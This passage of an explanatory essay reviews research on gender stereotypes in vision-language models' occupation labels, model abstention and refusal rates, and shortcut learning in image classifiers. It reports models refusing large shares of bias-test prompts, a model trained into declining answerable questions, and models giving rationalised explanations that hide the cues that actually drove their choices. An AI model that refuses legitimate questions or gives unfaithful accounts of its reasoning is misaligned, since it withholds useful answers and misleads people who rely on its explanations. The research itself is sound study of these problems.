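Suppose a model gives "chief executive" 80% for the male version of an executive and 60% for the female version. Then bias(*m*) is 0.2. If it gives "executive secretary" 50% for a male secretary and 70% for a female one, bias(*f*) is −0.2, and *B* is 0.2. A positive *B* means the model's answers follow the stereotype. The overall score is the average absolute value of *B* over 486 pairs of jobs.

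*B* averaged 3.09 percentage points across the 15 open models and three versions of the test. That is small, but in the most biased results *B* reached 37 points for dentist and dental hygienist, 34 for chief executive and executive secretary, and 31 for surgeon and surgical technologist. The direction of the bias also tended to match the real workforce, with an average correlation of 0.68 between a job's bias and its share of men or women.

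Gender can shift a model's answer even when the model has other evidence good enough to get most cases right. For aircraft pilots and flight attendants, accuracy was 86.7%, yet *B* was still 25 points. If gender mattered only as a tie-breaker, when the rest of the picture fits both jobs, that would explain the result for surgeons, since the model was right only 57.5% of the time on that pair, but it wouldn't explain the result for pilots and flight attendants.

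The main version of the test asked for "the male's" or "the female's" occupation, so the question changed along with the picture. Xiao and colleagues also ran a version that always referred to "the person", and most models' bias scores were somewhat lower but similar. The editing program may have added other problems, for example by changing a woman's clothes while making her look male. The researchers acknowledge that biases in the image generators could have affected their results.

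### Are stronger models more biased?

Xiao's team concluded that models become more biased as they become more capable. They called this trend "likely inevitable" because a model that fits real-world data better will also learn its stereotypes. Their figures seem to support this at first, since accuracy and overall bias have a correlation of about 0.86 across the 15 open models.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Change in accuracy when the options swap places (points) | Overall bias (points) |
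|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 49.58 | 70.66 | 0.22 |
| LLaVA1.5-7B | 52.15 | 95.66 | 1.85 |
| LLaVA1.5-13B | 59.08 | 81.08 | 2.91 |
| LLaVA1.6-13B | 67.70 | 59.77 | 3.29 |
| RLHF-V | 72.34 | 15.09 | 6.96 |
| Qwen-VL | 74.27 | 23.27 | 4.07 |
| InstructBLIP | 77.52 | 14.05 | 4.10 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 77.56 | 8.84 | 6.48 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 77.77 | 9.45 | 6.30 |

The third column suggests a more ordinary explanation, that LLaVA1.5-7B mostly chose answers by their position, whatever the picture showed. It was right 52.15% of the time on questions with two options, where guessing would average 50%, and its accuracy changed by almost 96 points when the options swapped places. Those two figures imply that it was right nearly every time when the correct job was in one position and about 4% of the time when it was in the other. Changing the person's gender could therefore hardly affect its answers.

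Its low bias score therefore doesn't show that it is fair. A program that answered at random would have 50% accuracy and zero bias, and a model that always identified the job with certainty would also have zero bias. Bias can appear only when a model uses the picture but still makes mistakes, so it may well rise at first as models improve and fall later.

A better test of the claim compares only the models that clearly used the pictures. Five of the 15 changed by less than 25 points when the options swapped places, and among these the correlation between accuracy and bias is only about −0.15. The most biased of the five, RLHF-V, is also the least accurate. InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2 have nearly the same accuracy, but mPLUG-Owl2 has over 50% more bias. Five models are too few to establish much, but they don't support the idea that the trend is inevitable.

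The researchers also suggested that larger language models and more training data increase bias, based on comparisons within the LLaVA family, but the same problem affects those comparisons. From LLaVA1.5-7B to LLaVA1.5-13B to LLaVA1.6-13B, bias rose from 1.85 to 3.29, while the effect of swapping the options fell from 96 points to 60. The later models may simply have based their answers on the picture more often.

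Xiao's team tested two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini-Pro, but only on the ten pairs of jobs with the most biased results. Gemini-Pro showed nearly three times as much bias as GPT-4o. GPT-4o also did better than InstructBLIP, the best open model, on a score that combines accuracy with low bias. So even in 2024, a highly capable model could have comparatively little bias. Both models are now well out of date, and their results differ too widely for either to be a good basis for predicting how the leading models of 2026 would score.

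### Guessing gender from the job

If models associate jobs with genders, they might also infer a person's gender from the job. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, by Arnau Marin-Llobet, Simon Henniger and Mahzarin Banaji of Harvard University, tested this with generated images of faceless workers. When the researchers asked four open models what the person was doing, three almost never mentioned gender. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes did, and described 80% of the delivery drivers as male.

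For 60 images per occupation, they then asked each model, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?"

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce (%) | "Male" guesses, lowest to highest of four models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 4.7 | 100 |
| Pilot | 7.0 | 58–88 |
| Scientist | 49.4 | 88–98 |
| Florist | 66.0 | 82–88 |
| Nurse | 87.3 | 33–58 |
| Hairdresser | 92.0 | 88–97 |
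| Babysitter | 93.2 | 72–97 |
| Makeup artist | 98.0 | 12–40 |

The models predicted "male" for almost everyone except makeup artists and some of the nurses and preschool teachers. Even hairdressers and babysitters came out as male, though matching jobs to stereotypes would have made them female. One model's response described flower shops as "typically associated with women" but still labeled the florist a man. The job affected the prediction, since nurses were labeled male much less often than construction workers, but the models also had a strong tendency to label an unidentified worker as a man.

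The team wanted to know whether the models had represented the hairdressers as male all along. In these models, each small patch of the image has its own list of numbers, which every layer of the language model revises. The researchers converted a patch's list at a given layer into the form the model uses for text, and found the 20 most similar words in a balanced collection of male words such as "father" and female words such as "mother". Each female word counts as +1 and each male word as −1, and the patch's score is the average:

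$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{20} \sum_{i=1}^{20} g_i$$

A patch close to 15 female words and 5 male ones would score +0.5. An image's score is the average of the 5% of patches with the strongest scores in either direction. Computing this score at every layer shows how the gender association changes before the model produces its answer.

The models associated images of firefighters and construction workers with men from the early layers to the last. They associated images of nurses and makeup artists with women throughout, although less strongly near the end. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the association was female in the middle layers but collapsed in the final ones and sometimes turned male. So the models could associate an image with women internally and still answer "male". A version of one model from before instruction tuning showed a milder form of the same collapse,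 which suggests that the pattern comes mostly from the earlier stage of training.

The researchers also tested whether the internal association affects a model's answers. At a middle layer of one model, Qwen2-VL, they removed the component of the patches' numbers that distinguishes female words from male ones. "Female" guesses for nurses fell from 65% to 30%. In a separate test, they added a female component for three of the occupations that had a female association internally but were labelled male in the answers. At a high enough strength, "female" guesses rose from about 22% to 100%, while adding random numbers of the same size changed little. The samples were small, with 20 to 30 images per occupation, and all four models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. But the results make it unlikely that the internal association has no effect on the answers.

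These experiments concern guesses about gender, so they don't show that the same associations change a job label. In one of them, the team edited images of nurses so that only the colour of the scrubs changed, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female association compared with blue ones. In the 2016 doctor–nurse experiment, the retrained network seemed to have improved because its saliency maps had moved from faces to uniforms. But uniforms can have gender associations too, so a map that highlights the clothes doesn't rule out gender as an influence on the label.

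## The view that a photograph cannot show what someone's job is

Scrubs are evidence of a person's job, but many photographs contain no such evidence. A woman waiting for a train in a grey coat could be a nurse, a judge or unemployed, and closer inspection of the picture won't show which. Some researchers therefore think many occupation errors occur because the question can't be answered from the image. They argue that a confident label in such cases can only come from a stereotype or from how common different jobs are.

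A guess based on a statistically accurate stereotype can still be wrong almost every time. Suppose 4% of working women and 0.5% of working men are nurses. A working woman is then eight times as likely as a working man to be a nurse, but a model that labels every working woman "nurse" will be wrong about 96% of them.

Better training can't get around this. Among photographs that look like *x*, no model can be right more often than

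$$\max_k P(k \mid x)$$

which is the share of the people in them who hold the most common job *k*. If that share is 5%, the best possible model scores 5%, and one that reports 80% confidence is badly overconfident.

The argument does not account for guesses that models make for reasons unrelated to people. LLaVA1.5-7B, for example, chose mostly by the position of the options. But forcing a model to choose an answer encourages that kind of guess too.

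### The audit of ImageNet's person categories

ImageNet is best known for the 1,000 categories that most researchers train on, only three of which describe people. The full collection had 21,841 categories, and 2,832 of them were kinds of person, from "trumpeter" to "policyholder". Its creators took the category names from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary, gathered pictures for each from search engines, and paid online workers to confirm that the pictures matched.

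In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) audited ImageNet's person categories. The team included Fei-Fei Li, one of the dataset's creators. Twelve graduate students first marked each label as safe, sensitive or offensive. Slurs counted as offensive, while religions and sexual orientations counted as sensitive because misapplying them could cause offence. The students had instructions to reject a label when in doubt and to ignore whether a picture could show it. They rejected 1,593 labels, which left 1,239.

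Online workers then rated how easy it was to form a mental image of each remaining label, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The median score was 2.60. Only 158 labels, under 6% of the original list, averaged 4 or more, and the team recommended training on these alone. They included "skier" (4.50) and "cashier" (4.20), but not "epidemiologist", "demographer" or "piano maker".

Some categories are easy to imagine but hard to identify in a photograph. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0, though nothing visible separates a daughter from any other woman. "Beekeeper" scored 4.6, and its pictures mostly show people with bees, but someone is still a beekeeper when no bees are around. Yang and colleagues raise both problems, so 158 is probably too high a count of the categories a photograph can show. A few of the low scores may be too low, because workers also marked down unfamiliar words.

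The team also trained a classifier on 143 of the safe categories. It was right 63.8% of the time on those that were easy to picture and 53.0% on the rest, where guessing would be right less than 1% of the time. The 53.0% is probably due largely to how ImageNet's creators collected the pictures, since search engines return the most distinctive images for a word. It may not mean that photographs show more than the raters thought. The classifier scored 89% on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, because many of the pictures showed ancient objects. A model can do well on such a test by learning the stereotyped images that search engines return for a job.

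### Crawford and Paglen's criticism

The scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen went further in their September 2019 essay *Excavating AI*. They write that "images do not describe themselves" and that what a picture means depends on who labels it, who looks at it and where. They say training sets rest on the assumptions that concepts are fixed and that a person's appearance has a fixed link to what the person is. They compare this to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces and bodies.

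Crawford and Paglen take their examples from ImageNet's person categories. One picture of a pregnant woman asleep on a plane had the label "snob". ImageNet also had separate categories for assistant and associate professors, although a promotion doesn't change how someone looks. Crawford and Paglen think that deleting offensive words or balancing the pictures can't easily fix these problems, because deciding what images of people mean is itself political.

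ImageNet's team announced its audit the same month. It had already disabled downloads of the full collection in January. According to The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen welcomed the removals as a first step but doubted how far "technical de-biasing" would resolve the deeper issues.

Their essay makes one claim about evidence, that a photograph cannot show what someone's job is, and another about authority, that someone has to decide which labels people get. The first is convincing for "associate professor" but much less so for a trumpeter with a trumpet at her lips. The second doesn't depend on accuracy, because a person could reasonably object even to a correct label.

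### Thirty-two labels for 420 faces

Adit Desai, Sudipta Roy and Mohna Chakraborty tested how models assign occupations when a picture contains almost no evidence of them, in *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models*, published in November 2025. They used 420 cropped faces of adults from FairFace, 30 for each combination of seven racial groups and two genders. Five open models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, had to choose from the 32 occupation labels. Nobody had recorded the people's jobs, so no answer could count as correct, and the researchers instead examined how the labels varied by group.

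The models gave "Homemaker" and "Social Worker" more often to women, and "Criminal" and "Business Owner" more often to men. Among women, they gave "Homemaker" and "Social Worker" most often to Indian women.

The models' explanations were even less consistent. Qwen-2.5-VL-3B labelled a smiling man "Engineer", on the grounds that smiling suggests a friendly and confident professional, and a smiling woman "Homemaker", also citing her smile. The same model cited a turban as a reason for "Criminal", while LLaVA-1.5-13B cited one as a reason for "Homemaker". If smiling supports whichever label fits the person's gender, it can't have decided the label. Desai and colleagues suspect that the explanations are rationalisations and that the choice was influenced by cues missing from them.

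Asking the models for reasons changed the results slightly. "Criminal" fell from 8 predictions to 5 across the five models. The peaks for "Homemaker" and "Business Owner" also fell, while the peak for "Social Worker" rose. The overall skew between groups remained.

The effect may have been so small because the required format put the label before the reasoning. These models write their output in order, so the written reasons could not affect the label. Only the request for reasons could have changed the label, perhaps by making one like "Criminal" less likely when a justification had to follow. Even if the reasons had come first, the models would still have had to choose a job from a face.

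With only thirty faces per group in the study, a drop of three "Criminal" labels could easily be chance. The models were small, and larger ones may behave differently. The most important limitation is that the models had to answer, so the results show which stereotypes appear under a forced choice, not how often a model would produce them otherwise.

### The case for reading jobs from photographs

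But uniforms, tools and tasks often do show someone's job. Even some of the cropped face photographs contained evidence. In one, the person was speaking into a microphone, and the model's output was "Musician". Ordinary photographs usually show more, and people use that evidence all the time, as Shao and colleagues did when they chose occupations for their early recogniser.

CLIP failed to recognise male nurses whom human annotators had identified from the same photographs, so some errors can't be blamed on asking a question that a photograph can't answer.

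This reply is persuasive, but the evidence that people can reliably tell someone's job from a photograph is weaker than it seems. Annotators mostly agree on who looks like a nurse but rarely know whether the person is one, so a benchmark's "correct" occupation is often just the job that several of them thought likely. Yang and colleagues also note that people tend to say yes when asked whether a picture contains a given thing.

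A guess can still be useful if it is calibrated, meaning that the labels a model gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Suppose a right label is worth 1, a wrong one costs *c*, and no label is worth 0. Giving a label with probability *p* of being right is then worthwhile when

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

When a model sorts holiday photographs, a wrong label might do only a quarter as much harm as a right label does good, so a 20% chance of being right is enough to justify giving a label. If a wrong label does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the chance must be above 90%.

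### Three photographs

If a photograph shows someone in a helmet and breathing apparatus spraying water on a burning house, "firefighter" is almost certainly right. The person could be a volunteer who teaches mathematics for a living, but for most purposes that hardly matters. If a model answers "construction worker", it has misread the photograph, and the difficulty of telling someone's job from a photograph doesn't explain the error.

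The sceptics are right about a photograph of a surgeon riding a bus in a jumper and jeans. A model that answers "surgeon" has either been lucky or used something like the person's age and gender. An accuracy test would mark that answer correct and "cannot tell" wrong.

An actor in a police uniform standing beside a patrol car is a harder case for both sides, because the picture contains good evidence for the wrong answer. If 98 of 100 people photographed this way are police officers, "probably a police officer" is the best available guess, and a well-calibrated model will get the actor wrong. The defender has to accept such errors in order to be right about the 98 officers. The sceptic is correct that the picture shows only a uniform, but would also withhold the label from those officers. If a film crew is visible behind the actor, the person is less likely to be an officer, and a model that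 ignores the crew has made an avoidable mistake.

### Changing the question

Developers can respond by labelling the visible activity, allowing "cannot tell" as an answer, or dropping occupation labels altogether.

| | Firefighter at a fire | Surgeon in street clothes | Actor in a police uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model must name a job | Firefighter | A guess | Police officer (wrong) |
| Label what is visible | Spraying water on a burning house | Riding a bus | Standing by a patrol car in police uniform |
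| Allow "cannot tell" | Firefighter | Cannot tell | Probably a police officer (wrong, but hedged) |
| Drop the category | No job label | No job label | No job label |

Labelling what is visible gives a true answer for all three pictures. Yang and colleagues similarly ask whether "person interacting with a basketball" would be a better category than "basketball player". In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, models typically gave descriptions of this kind, such as "the person is arranging flowers". But models misread activities too. Crawford and Paglen describe a drone system for spotting violence whose developers trained it on 25 volunteers miming punches, stabbings and other attacks, with no examples of harmless actions that look similar. Labels such as "person holding a chart" may also be of little use to someone searching for pictures of nurses.

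Allowing the answer "cannot tell" still leaves room for an occupation label when the evidence is good. *DeepBias* (2026), a test of social bias, lets a model answer yes, no or something like "Cannot determine". The evidence supports only the last answer, and the test counts every yes or no as bias. That is a little too strict, because a model that picked yes or no at random would be counted as biased even though its answers followed no stereotype.

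ImageNet (2021) took the most drastic option, announcing in a March update the removal of 2,702 person categories, about 95% of those in the full collection. The 1,000 categories that most researchers use didn't change. Removal doesn't affect copies that people had already downloaded, and Crawford and Paglen worry that it also makes it harder to trace where a deployed system's labels came from. Removal also does little about models like CLIP, because users can type in any job title.

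### How often models decline to answer

Current models can respond that a picture doesn't contain the answer, but they often don't unless prompted to. *Knowing What Not to Answer* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) tested models with questions about roles, relationships and intentions that a scene suggests but can't confirm, such as whether a woman with a suitcase is saying goodbye before a holiday. A response passed if it stated that the picture couldn't confirm this or clearly marked its answer as a guess. GPT-5 passed 34% of the time, Gemini-2.5-Flash 39% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 52%. With instructions on when to correct, hedge or refuse, these rates rose to 57%, 71% and 86%.

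*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tested newer models on 300 questions about counts, text, visual details and positions. Half could not be answered from the picture, often because something was too small or hidden. The researchers asked the models each question directly, then separately asked whether a viewer could reliably answer it from the image.

| Model | Unanswerable: declined when asked plainly (%) | Unanswerable: judged unanswerable (%) | Answerable: judged answerable (%) |
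|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 22.5 | 96.7 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0 | 86.0 | 93.3 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 14.6 | 98.7 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9 | 89.4 | 90.1 |

All four models were much better at judging whether a question could be answered than at declining to answer when it couldn't. Claude-Haiku-4.5's 98.7% overstates its ability, because it also rejected most of the answerable questions. In two older Qwen models, the internal values just before the answer could be used to tell the two kinds of question apart well, even when the models were simply asked the question. He and Chen suspect that training rewards models for answering whether or not the evidence is there. Most of these models are small or cheap, so the leading ones may do better.

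A simpler test is to ask the question without the picture. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B never refused to answer when the image was missing. Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial layout but only 21 of 700 about counting.

None of these tests is mainly about jobs. The closest evidence comes from *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 300 prompts from each of four bias tests. On the test with questions like "Is this person a CEO or a secretary?", Qwen2.5-VL-32B refused 35% of prompts, GPT-5 52% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 81%. On the other three, which also ask about people's traits, GPT-5 refused between 49% and 97%.

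GPT-5 withheld an answer more often here than on Kim's questions about unconfirmed roles and intentions. The questions differ in several ways, but one possible explanation is that safety training teaches models to avoid sensitive topics more than to detect missing evidence. Such a model might refuse to label the firefighter at the fire but still guess who is going on holiday.

Training can also make a model too cautious. When Kim and colleagues trained InternVL3-2B only on questions that required it to withhold all or part of an answer, its success rate on fully answerable questions fell from 77% to 38%. Adding some answerable questions to the training raised this to 60%, and a further round that rewarded good answers raised it to 70%. After that round, the model properly handled 85% of the questions whose answers could not be confirmed, compared with 18% at the start.

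Refusing to name someone's job from a photograph doesn't remove a model's association between jobs and gender. Hirota and colleagues gave models a face photograph, presented as the user's own, and asked for a story about an imaginary person. No model refused, and the characters' jobs varied with the user's apparent gender, with more mechanics for men and more nurses for women. On a scale where 0 means no difference between men and women and 100 means the largest possible difference, GPT-5's stories scored 14.5 and InternVL3.5-14B's scored 48.

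## Whether the training data or the learning process selects the cue

Researchers disagree about why image models learn to link nurses with women, or tennis courts with tennis. One explanation is the training data. If most pictures of nurses show women, gender helps to predict the label, and any competent learner will use it. The other is the learning process. Several cues usually fit the training images, and a network relies more on some of them for reasons that have little to do with how well they predict.

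If the training data alone determined which cues a model uses, the model would use a shortcut only as far as it improved predictions, and not at all when another cue already gave the right label every time. Different networks trained on the same images would also use the same cues. If the learning process matters too, a network should sometimes use the less reliable of two cues, and changing its design or training should change which cue it uses, even with the same images.

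### Several rules that fit the same images

Geirhos and colleagues point out that at least three rules fitted the training images in the star-and-moon experiment. A network could classify the images by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. The network learned position, although shape fitted the labels equally well.

Its design probably did. The network was fully connected, so it had a separate weight for every pixel and could easily learn that white pixels in the top right mean "star". A CNN, which applies the same filters everywhere, would have avoided this shortcut, as Geirhos and colleagues note. They sort decision rules into four levels, which look like this for the stars and moons:

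| Rule | Training images | New images, same layout | New images, different layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Memorise each training image | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Go by position | Works | Works | Fails |
| Go by shape | Works | Works | Works |

The usual test covers only the first two columns, so it can't distinguish between the last two rules. Collecting more images of the same kind doesn't help, because a rule based on position will fit those images too.

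### One step of training

A small calculation shows how learning can favour a cue just because it is large. Suppose a model has to tell conductors ($y = +1$) from traffic officers ($y = -1$) from two numbers per image. The first, $x_1 = 0.2y$, describes what the person is holding. It is always right but small, because a baton changes few pixels. The second, $x_2$, describes the background, a stage or a street. It has size 1 but is not always right, with $x_2 = y$ in 90% of the images and $x_2 = -y$ in the other 10%, the exceptions.

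The model is a logistic regression, the simplest kind of classifier. It computes a score $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and answers "conductor" if the score is positive. The penalty for each image is $\log(1+e^{-ys})$, the two-label version of the usual $-\log p$. When both weights are zero, each image pushes them by half of *y* times its cues. The average of $yx_1$ is 0.2 and the average of $yx_2$ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so one step at learning rate 1 gives

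$$w_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.2 = 0.1, \qquad w_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.8 = 0.4$$

The held object now contributes 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to the score, and the background contributes 0.4, which is 20 times as much. In the exceptions, where the two disagree, the background determines the prediction, so the model gets every one wrong. A cue's size increases its weight and also multiplies that weight in the score, so a cue five times as large has a 25-fold advantage. The background's lower reliability only reduces this to 20-fold.

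That isn't where training ends. As the model becomes confident about the typical images, their penalties shrink and the exceptions have more influence. A known result for data like this, where some set of weights classifies every image correctly, is that gradient descent gradually approaches the direction of the *maximum-margin* solution. This is the smallest set of weights for which *ys* is at least 1 on every training image. Here the conditions are

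$$0.2w_1 + w_2 \ge 1 \quad\text{(typical images)}, \qquad 0.2w_1 - w_2 \ge 1 \quad\text{(exceptions)}$$

Adding them gives $w_1 \ge 5$, and the smallest solution is $w_1 = 5$, $w_2 = 0$. So training would drop the shortcut in this example, given enough time.

### Stopping too soon

"Enough time" can be very long. At the same learning rate, the model takes about 250 steps to get the exceptions right, with weights of roughly 7.1 and 1.4. Until then its accuracy stays at exactly 90%, so an engineer watching only accuracy might reasonably stop training. After that, the background's weight settles near 1.1 while the held object's weight grows ever more slowly. The background's contribution to the score takes about 2.5 million steps to fall to a tenth of the held object's.

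Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied this slow forgetting in general. For linear models with a true cue that is always right, and data whose maximum-margin solution ignores the shortcut, they proved that after training time *t*

$$\frac{\text{shortcut's contribution}}{\text{true cue's contribution}} \;\le\; C\,\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t}$$

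where *p* is how often the shortcut agrees with the label and *C* is a constant. The numerator is zero at *p* = 0.5, 2.2 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99. Because *t* appears only inside a logarithm, training for ten times as long barely helps. They called this failure a *statistical skew*.

To test for it in real networks, they made two copies of each image in a set, one with an added cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that disagreed. Then they duplicated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates contain no new information and don't change the maximum-margin solution, yet networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the added cue. This happened with a fully connected network on handwritten digits and with a ResNet on small photographs. So the training data influence which cue a network uses through how often each image appears, as well as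 through which rules fit.

### Memorising the exceptions

Noise in the training data can keep a model from dropping the shortcut. If the conductor's baton is hidden in some images, it is no longer a fully reliable cue, and the background adds information that even a perfect learner should use. The training data then explains at least some of the model's reliance on the background.

Irrelevant details can let a model fit its training images while still relying mostly on the background. Suppose the model has only ten training images, one of them an exception, and each has a unique detail of size 1, such as a particular stain on a curtain. The maximum-margin solution now gives a weight of about 0.72 to the held object, 0.62 to the background and 1.48 to the exception's own detail, with small weights on the other details. The model gets all ten images right, but it does so by memorising the exception's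 detail. The background still contributes more than four times as much to the score as the held object, so the model will mislabel a new conductor standing in a street.

Memorising becomes less efficient when there are many exceptions. With 100 images and ten exceptions, the same calculation gives a contribution of 0.59 for the held object and 0.32 for the background, so the model classifies new exceptions correctly. But real photographs contain far more detail unique to each image than a single stain.

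In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a logistic regression model on 1,000 examples. Each example had a true cue of size 1 that was always right, a shortcut of size 10 that was right 90% of the time, and 298 random numbers. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model classified every training example correctly. On new examples where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, which is worse than guessing. The model had fewer weights than training examples, so the failure wasn't due to an oversized model.

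In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of the random numbers by training a model with and without them. As in the example above, the shortcut was right 90% of the time and the scaling favoured it five to one. Without the random numbers, the model learned the shortcut first and then switched to the true cue, but with them it kept the shortcut and memorised the exceptions. They found signs of the same behaviour in Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs in which most water birds appear in front of water. They estimated how much a model's answer for each training image depended on having seen that image, and found more dependence for the exceptions, such as water birds on land.

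Nagarajan's team found a related problem, which they called a *geometric skew*, that doesn't require unique details. On both handwritten digits and small photographs, a classifier using only the true cue needed larger weights to fit more training images, perhaps because larger sets include harder ones. Fitting only the few exceptions to the shortcut therefore takes smaller weights on the true cue than fitting every image. The maximum-margin solution uses the shortcut for most images and adds just enough of the true cue to get the exceptions right.

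Puli and colleagues blame the preference for maximum margins and propose training penalties that avoid it. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that this can't be the only cause. They analysed linear networks trained on squared error, which doesn't reward ever-larger margins. Suppose the training images form groups that lie in different directions. If a group makes up a share π of the images and its centre is at distance *m*, the final weight on its direction has size

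$$w = \frac{\pi m}{\sigma^2 + \pi m^2}$$

where σ² is the spread within groups. With no spread, this is 1/*m* whatever the group's share. With *m* = 1 and σ² = 0.5, a group with 90% of the images gets a weight of 0.64 and one with 10% gets 0.17. The larger group dominates after training has finished, even without a preference for maximum margins. Penalising large outputs didn't change the balance between the weights.

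### Simple cues

In the examples so far, the favoured cue has been larger or more common. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested whether networks also favour simpler cues. They counted a cue as simpler if the boundary between two labels needs fewer straight pieces. The boundary needs one piece if every value above zero means "yes" and every value below means "no", but six if the answer alternates across seven bands of values.

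In their image experiment, each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard networks, including a ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Replacing the vehicle with a random one barely changed accuracy, while replacing the digit reduced it to chance. The networks were capable of recognising vehicles, since one of them scored 95.4% when trained on the vehicles alone.

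The digit was also the more reliable cue in practice, so the training data could still explain that figure. In a second experiment, Shah and colleagues generated data with one simple cue that could give at most 95% accuracy and many seven-band cues, each of which could give 100%. Small networks relied entirely on the simple cue and scored about 95% on new data. Without the simple cue, the same networks reached 100%. The training data can't explain this reliance, because the simple cue added nothing to what the others already provided. One of the networks also got 99.8% of its training data right, more than the simple cue allows, so it had probably memorised many of the exceptions.

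These results depend on artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers used partly synthetic images because they had no rigorous general definition of a feature. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that there is still no agreed definition of "simple" either. This makes the theory hard to apply to photographs of people, because researchers may call a cue simple just because the network chose it.

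Networks also differ in how strongly they are biased towards simple functions. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), researchers trained small networks to predict a number from a picture of a digit beside a coloured band, where either the digit or the colour was enough to give the answer. They varied the activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input. Networks biased towards simple functions used the colour. Networks relied most on the digit when the level of complexity they favoured matched that of the digits. The images were the same throughout, so the network's design must have influenced which cue it used.

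### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate the two explanations more directly. They call how reliably a cue indicates the label its *predictivity*, and how easily a network can extract and use it its *availability*. Since even an ideal learner should use a shortcut that adds information, they compare a network with the statistically best classifier for the same data:

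$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

The second term is the reliance that the data justify. Anything left over comes from the learning process.

In one experiment, each image contained a coloured circle and a coloured square, and the colour of each shape helped predict the label. When both colours predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, a ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape. When the circle was less reliable than the square but sufficiently larger, the network relied on the circle more than was optimal. In other tests by the same researchers, deeper networks had a stronger shortcut bias.

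They also measured the bias on Waterbirds. As the background became a better predictor of the label, the network's accuracy on waterbirds shown on land and landbirds shown on water fell much more than the best classifier's did. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background or removing the background's colour all improved accuracy on those images. The network therefore relied on the background partly because there was so much of it.

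Hermann's team found linear models nearly unbiased, which seems to conflict with Puli's result for logistic regression. Lim and colleagues also disagree with Hermann's theory, and they attribute this to its assumption that images within a group differ very little. In their formula above, removing that variation also removes the larger group's advantage. Real photographs vary a lot, so Hermann's result probably doesn't apply to them.

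Lim's team then tested a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on celebrity portraits, and found that the shortcut labels were less predictive but more available than the true ones. This fits Hermann's account, but the team chose the shortcut labels by inspecting what the trained network predicted, so the test is better for describing a shortcut than for forecasting one.

### Frequencies and network designs

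Some available cues are hard for people to notice. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from gradual changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine stripes (high frequencies). A *frequency shortcut* is a small set of these patterns that is enough for a network to recognise a category. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched for such sets in four ImageNet networks, including CNNs and transformers. For each category, they kept about 5% of the frequencies and tested the network on the resulting images.

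All four networks had learned frequency shortcuts. The most extreme was for "window screen", where a ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the complete photographs but 94% of the filtered ones, apparently because the content that the filter removed had hindered recognition. The filter may also have made other things look like window screens, but these percentages would not show that because they cover only photographs of real window screens.

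The shortcuts mostly corresponded to textures. Networks did better on categories with shortcuts when the images had noise or blur, which leave much of the texture intact, and worse when the images were paintings, cartoons or toys. The network with the most frequency shortcuts also did well on corrupted images. It seemed to use the shortcuts alongside other information, so learning an easy cue doesn't always stop a network from learning a harder one.

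Comparisons between network designs are less settled. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) added a small white square to images from four standard collections, in a different position for each category. They tested networks on images with and without the square. Transformers relied on the square most, followed by fully connected networks and then CNNs. Higher learning rates increased this reliance.

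Longer training also increased it, the opposite of what happened in the conductor example. This is probably because the square always matched the label. Without exceptions in the training data, even long training doesn't push a network towards the true cue.

Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in an expanded study with the same title, also tested transformers without positional encodings, which represent the position of each patch. They report in the abstract that these models were especially prone to shortcuts, but in the results that the models did almost as well as CNNs. The results make more sense, because position should be harder to use as a cue without those encodings. All of these experiments used small images with an artificial cue, so the ranking may not hold for large models trained on photographs of people.

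### What this suggests about people

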